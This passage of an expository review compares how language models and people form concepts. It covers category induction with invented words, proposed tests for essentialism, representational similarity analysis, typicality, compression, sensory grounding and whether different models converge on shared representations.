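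Larger models extended properties less. With the same amount of invented text, the effect was strongest in the smallest Pythia model and in the smaller of the two OLMo models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, so it gains less from grouping things. Their measurements support this, since larger Pythia models learned the individual facts faster but were slower to generalise. The result may not hold for current chatbots, which are far larger and were trained on many different sentences about real animals.

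A model gradually forgot the groups it had learned after training on the sentences stopped. It also learned a conflicting grouping of the same names less well than a model that had not been trained on the first grouping. Yet the prompt could override the learned groups without further training. When it contained enough example sentences of a different grouping, the models extended new properties according to that grouping.

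These results show that predicting text is enough to produce a simple form of category-based induction. They don't show that the models use categories in addition to similarity, because the two always coincide in this experiment, where bisder and ruper belong together because they share properties. Gelman and Markman separated the two by showing people a blackbird that looked like a bat. A comparable test would tell the model that something belongs to one group but shares most of its properties with another. Sobotka and colleagues cite a 2025 study of real categories by Juan Diego Rodriguez and others, in which both taxonomy and similarity helped to explain what models inferred.

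### Testing for belief in an essence

A model could extend properties from one Kazakh to another without treating Kazakhs as a natural kind, just as people generalise about judges without treating judges as one. Researchers can test models for something like essentialism by adapting the stories that psychologists and anthropologists have told people. The stories need changing because a model may have read the published answers, and its developers may have trained it in how to talk about real ethnic groups.

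Invented peoples would avoid both problems. Suppose a baby born to the Velun grows up among the Orrast and never meets another Velun. The better question, as with the Torguuds, is how she will behave, not whether she is a Velun. If the Velun greet strangers by bowing and the Orrast by clapping, a researcher could calculate

$$E = \log \frac{p(\text{she bows})}{p(\text{she claps})}.$$

A positive value would mean that the model predicts that birth matters more than upbringing. The researcher should also swap the two customs, in case the model assigns bowing a higher probability regardless of the story. The same kind of story should then be told about a calf raised by pigs, a child from another clan and a judge's daughter raised by bakers. If the model treats the Velun as a natural kind, its answers about them should be closer to its answers about the calf than to those about the judge's daughter.

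Healers need a different explanation, since people can have evur without being born to healers. A researcher could ask a model whether a man with a perfect record of rites and cures might still not be a real healer, and whether a properly appointed judge might still not be a real judge. A model that treats "healer" as a pseudo-natural kind and "judge" as an ordinary position should answer that the man might not be a real healer but that the judge is a real judge.

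Researchers could also test a model with a general statement about an unfamiliar group, either that its members have unusually dense bones or that they eat only at night for religious reasons. If the model responded as Noyes and Keil's participants did, only the statement about bones would make it more likely to say that something inborn makes the members alike.

The model's general statements about such groups may not match these answers. Like Tsoloo, a model might say that upbringing decides what people are like and still predict that the Velun girl will bow. Vezo adults and Torguuds also disagree about adopted children, so researchers would need to say whose judgments they are comparing the model with.

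Even if a model answered as the Torguuds did, it might only be reproducing the way people write about ethnic groups. Researchers could get better evidence by looking for a direction in the model's activations that affects whether it still classifies a painted horse as a horse. If removing that direction also changed its answers about the healer and the Velun girl, but not about the judge, the model would be using part of the same representation for animals and for people.

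## Where learned representations differ

One language model may represent a robin with two thousand numbers and another with eight thousand, and the numbers in the two lists don't correspond. Researchers have no such list for a person. To compare these systems, they usually look at how each one relates the same things to one another, for example whether it treats a robin as more like a sparrow than a trout.

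### Comparing patterns of similarity

Researchers usually compare the two systems with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. They record how different every pair of items is for each system, then check whether the pairs fall in the same order for both. The invented numbers below are a person's ratings and the distances between a model's activations, with ranks in brackets.

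| Pair | Person's rating of the difference, out of 10 | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow | 1 (1) | 0.1 (1) |
| Robin and trout | 6 (2) | 0.5 (3) |
| Sparrow and trout | 7 (3) | 0.4 (2) |

Both treat the two birds as the most similar pair, but they disagree about which bird is more like the trout. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $m$ is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

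$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(0+1+1)}{3 \times 8} = 0.5.$$

Only the order matters, so the score isn't affected by the person using a scale of 0 to 10 while the model's distances are all below 1. Three items allow only four possible scores, so real comparisons use many more items, and a hundred items form 4,950 pairs.

A single score for all those pairs can hide where two systems agree and where they differ. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) gives an example with 20 invented points in five groups. The two systems arrange the groups in the same way, but the points within each group have swapped positions. RSA gives 0.93, although the correlation is −0.16 when only the closest neighbours count. In the opposite case, the systems agree perfectly within each group but arrange the groups differently,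 and RSA gives only 0.14. So two systems could get a high score because both separate birds from furniture, even if they disagree about whether a robin is more like a sparrow or a penguin.

### Broad categories and typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with some of the classic experiments on typicality. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from work by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and took vectors for these items from more than 40 models. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, without using the category labels.

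The researchers scored how well the models' groups matched people's, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning identical groups. The average was about 0.45 for the models' fixed word vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an old Google model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in instead of predicting the next word. Even word2vec did about as well as recent models. In OLMo-7B, the score had reached about 0.45 after 100,000 of the 557,000 training steps that the researchers examined.

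Shani and colleagues also measured how close the vector for each item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category's name, such as "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. With fixed word vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Correlations were generally even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best. They concluded that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss their internal structure.

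The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. Closeness to the word "bird" is an odd measure of typicality. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members share a lot with the other members, so the natural test would be how close "robin" is to "sparrow", "thrush" and other birds. The category's name may behave differently, because writers have more reason to mention that an emu is a bird than that a robin is. This could bring "emu" closer to "bird" without making emus typical. Sakata and colleagues' results suggest something similar, since the average of a category's members identified the category much less well than a direction they calculated from the model.

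### Compression

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models divide things up. A few broad categories are simple but lump together things that differ, while many narrow ones preserve the differences but take more information to specify. Their measure adds these two costs. For $N$ items, with $n_c$ of them in category $c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c\Big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2.$$

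The part in brackets is complexity, the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. The other part is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and its category's average $\bar e_c$. The researchers set $\beta$ to 1, and a lower total counts as more efficient.

Suppose a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a sparrow at 1, a trout at 4 and a salmon at 5.

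| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Birds and fish | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin with trout, sparrow with salmon | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Grouping the birds and the fish separately gives the lowest total. Shani and colleagues used k-means to divide the models' vectors into different numbers of groups, and the total was always lower than for the human categories. They concluded that models favour compression, whereas people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning and support flexible reasoning.

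The comparison favours the models because the distortion term uses their own vectors, and k-means finds groups that make this term small. Almost any categories that someone chose for another reason would do worse. If the people who put the robin with the trout did so because both live near their village, their grouping would still get a total of 5, however useful it was to them. A fairer test would also calculate distortion using distances from people's own similarity judgments, and check whether human categories then did better than the models' groups. The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's vectors, but it is weak evidence about how efficiently people think.

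### Concepts from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a closer match between models and people. They gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. With 24 examples of the task in its prompt, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers used the activation the model computed from the description as its representation of the concept, which avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat".

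They then compared these activations with people's judgments, mostly about everyday objects, and with FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Predicting which of three objects people would call the odd one out | 52% | 43% |
| Assigning objects to human categories | 91% | 78% |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out 33% of the time. People disagree about these choices, so even an ideal method could reach only about 68%. The model's score was a little over halfway between these two figures.

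The activations also contained graded information. Xu and colleagues used them to predict people's ratings for 52 pairs of a category and a property, such as animals and speed. The median correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was 0.82, and only the ratings of clothing by age showed no sign of a correlation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models represent only the boundaries of categories.

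Much of the apparent disagreement with Shani and colleagues comes from the methods. Xu and colleagues gave the model a full description and had it infer the concept, whereas Shani and colleagues used the words themselves, either alone or in a simple prompt. The category scores aren't comparable either, because Xu and colleagues started from categories that people had labelled and checked which one each object most resembled. This is much easier than discovering the categories from unlabelled vectors. Xu and colleagues also had no typicality ratings. Given their results, a better measure would probably find more typicality in the models than Shani and colleagues did, but testing this would require applying Xu and colleagues' method to the classic items.

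Xu and colleagues point out that models work one token at a time and don't necessarily use the activations they compute from descriptions when they generate text. This could be one reason why a model whose activations reflect fine differences between trees still answers "oak" almost every time.

### Colour, texture and touch

The gap is most consistent for properties that people learn through their senses. Llama 3 70B was worst at predicting the odd one out when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also tried to use the model's activations to reconstruct dimensions that other researchers had derived from people's choices. Colour-related dimensions were the hardest to recover, followed by texture and shape.

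The same gap appeared when both were used to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The model's activations predicted this activity well in areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. But in areas that handle the early stages of vision, the dimensions from people's choices predicted it better than the model's activations did.

This difference can arise even if the model has learned well from text. Xu and colleagues compare the model to people blind from birth, who learn about colour mostly by inference and know different things about it from sighted people. Writers also have little reason to say that a banana is yellow when their readers have all seen one.

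An earlier paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found much the same weakness when it compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 concepts. Both models matched people well on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. This training also seemed to help with touch, perhaps because people can often tell from a picture that something is rough or soft. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), research from 2025 again found weaker agreement on sensory and motor ratings.

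*The Grounding Gap* also tested abstract concepts, which have no colour or texture. When people list the properties of these concepts, they often mention sensations, emotions and social situations. In two experiments, 21 models listed properties too, and their answers differed substantially and consistently from people's. But sparse autoencoders found features inside Google's Gemma models that respond to these aspects of experience. The models may therefore hold some of this information without including it when they list a concept's properties.

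### How much people differ

A model may differ from the average person no more than another person does. Few studies that compare models with people test this, although psychologists have known since McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment that people disagree about category membership. Xu and colleagues' limit of 68% on the odd-one-out task is useful for testing it.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured such differences by asking 125 people to describe nine concepts in their own words, using 100 to 150 characters for each. A language model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together turned each definition into a vector. For two people's definitions of the same concept, the researchers calculated

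$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. Identical definitions have a difference of 0, and vectors at right angles have one of 0.5. The researchers' measure of how widely people share a concept is 1 minus the average difference.

| | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Plant 0.787 | Flower 0.814 | Rose 0.846 |
| Made | Clothing 0.809 | Jacket 0.847 | Blazer 0.833 |
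| Social | Game 0.789 | Board game 0.815 | Chess 0.822 |

People differed most about the broadest concept in each row. That seems reasonable, since one person may think of plants as things that grow in soil and another as things that make food from sunlight. The scale is compressed, so scores look high even when definitions differ. Definitions of a rose and a jacket score about 0.67, and definitions of a rose and a flower score about 0.80. Two definitions of "plant" are on average slightly less alike than a definition of "rose" and one of "flower".

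The three natural concepts were no more widely shared than the others. Some philosophers and psychologists would have expected them to be, because the natural world, or people's belief in hidden essences, should keep different people's concepts alike. But nine concepts, one per cell of the table, are too few to show that natural kinds in general have no advantage, and most of the participants were young and not native speakers of English. Durstewitz and Buehler also cite brain-imaging research in which social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people, and other work in which people differed more about abstract concepts than concrete ones.

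The failures of the classical view suggest that definitions are an imperfect guide to what people represent, so Durstewitz and Buehler tested whether people's definitions predicted their other judgments. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of something. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description whose vector was closer to that of their own definition. These predictions were right 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people repeated their own choices 89% of the time. But predictions from a different participant's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so a definition mostly predicted what people in general would choose, and only a little of what it predicted was specific to the person who wrote it.

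That weakens another of their results. For each concept, they divided the variation in $\delta$ into parts due to the two individuals and to their particular pairing. The individuals accounted for 65% to 73%, because some people's definitions were far from nearly everyone else's. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as evidence that people have stable personal versions of a concept. But each person defined each concept only once, and a careless or strangely worded definition would also be far from all the others, even if the person's concept was ordinary. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help, as it did with the bookends.

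People also tend to miss these differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Louis Marti and colleagues found that people are strongly inclined to assume others share their understanding of a word. A user may make the same assumption about a chatbot.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so we might expect them to differ less than people do. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes within three families, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. For each model, the study calculated the similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens, then correlated the results between models. The correlations were usually high, though Gemma 2 was an exception. Some of the larger Llama 3 models store separate vectors for reading a token (embeddings) and for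 predicting it (unembeddings). In these models, the similarities between unembeddings matched those in the rest of the family, but the similarities between embeddings did not.

Lee and colleagues also used this likeness to transfer steering vectors between models. They fitted a formula that converts one model's unembedding vectors into another's, then applied it to steering vectors. After conversion, a vector that changed the behaviour of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters also worked on the model with 8 billion.

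The closest neighbours of some tokens had more in common than those of others. In GPT-2, the closest neighbours of "Nissan" were other car makers, those of "2018" were other years, and those of "East" were mostly other directions. The neighbours of fragments such as "acial" and "oit" had little in common. But models in the same family use the same tokens and probably much of the same training text, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether models that learned separately would form the same categories.

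In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Xu and colleagues' results seem to support it for language models. Across 67 models, those that were better at naming a concept from its description were also more similar in how they arranged the concepts.

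Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that size alone can make two models look more similar than they are. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few items, unrelated activations can partly match by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances to find a good match between two 12-layer models and 6,400 between two 80-layer models.

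To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one of the models, so that its activation for "robin" might be compared with the other model's for "hammer", and calculate the similarity again. They repeat this many times to learn what unrelated activations would produce. If shuffled items rarely score above 0.4, then a real score of 0.6 becomes

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.33,$$

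and anything below 0.4 becomes zero. When researchers report the best match among all the layers, the shuffled comparisons use the best match too.

After this correction, overall similarity between text and image models no longer clearly increased with size, but agreement about neighbours remained. Measures of this agreement calculate what share of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%, whatever the size of the models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models are converging on which things are near one another, but not on how far apart they are.

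Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models using ordinary sentences from the web. The RSA correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 across pairs that were very close in at least one of the models. This result is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' findings, although it seems to be the opposite. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases with model size, whereas Wu and Khosla asked whether the same models agree more about near or distant pairs. Wu and Khosla also compared the order of the distances, and Gröger and colleagues had likewise found that models don't share this order. For example, two models could both list the sparrow and the finch among a robin's neighbours, yet disagree about which is closer. Part of the drop may be because close pairs have similar distances, so small random differences easily change their order.

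Conclusions about learned representations depend heavily on the choice of measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a related point about neighbours and overall similarity. The measures differ in how much of the arrangement they cover and in whether they compare distances or only the identities of the neighbours.

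None of these comparisons ranks everyday categories by how much models disagree about them. Wu and Khosla come closest, but they compared kinds of sentences. Models agreed about as well on paraphrases of one sentence (0.50) as on a varied set of sentences (0.48), but less well on sentences with the same grammatical form and different words (0.33). Their results on close pairs suggest looking for disagreement in fine distinctions between categories. Models probably agree that a robin is more like a sparrow than a hammer, and may disagree more about whether it is more like a sparrow or a wren.

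### Eighty-one languages

Models also learn from text by speakers of different languages, who may relate the same things differently. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used RSA to compare 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They used two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, to measure how much the words for these concepts differed from one another within each language, then compared the results for all 3,240 pairs of languages. The table gives the average correlations.

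| Concepts | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| All 196 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sociocultural | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Nature and motion | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Languages differed most in how they related concepts from nature and motion, and least in how they related sociocultural concepts. This held in both encoders and when the researchers grouped the concepts differently. The result may seem to contradict evidence that people everywhere classify plants and animals in similar ways.

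But the names of the groups are misleading. The sociocultural group contains numbers, colours, times, properties, actions and made things, while kinship terms are grouped with parts of the body. The result for the sociocultural group therefore provides little evidence about categories such as "healer" or "judge". Numbers probably have much the same relations in any language, since four always comes between three and five. Wang and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which numbers and quantities matched across languages better than natural kinds and common actions did. Their "nature and motion" group also mixes animals and plants with landscapes and ways of moving, so the result doesn't show that animals in particular vary more.

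The correlations are also extremely low, although they are better than chance: the real match in each group was better than all 2,000 matches with shuffled labels. It is hard to believe that speakers of different languages agree so little about how basic things are related. The encoders probably represent many of the languages poorly, especially when given a single word without a sentence around it. The researchers had to leave out Javanese because more than half of its words had identical vectors. Poor vectors would lower the correlations for every kind of concept, and could lower them more for some kinds than others.

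More distantly related languages differed more in all four groups of concepts. For sociocultural concepts, the difference also increased with the geographic distance between their speakers. This could reflect contact between neighbouring communities, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure contact directly.

The learned representations predict that speakers of different languages will agree more about sociocultural concepts than about nature and motion. This may not hold for animals, because the Itza' and Michigan groups agreed substantially in the mammal studies. Researchers could test the prediction by asking speakers of several of the 81 languages to judge the same animals, numbers and tools, using pictures where possible so that the names don't influence the answers.
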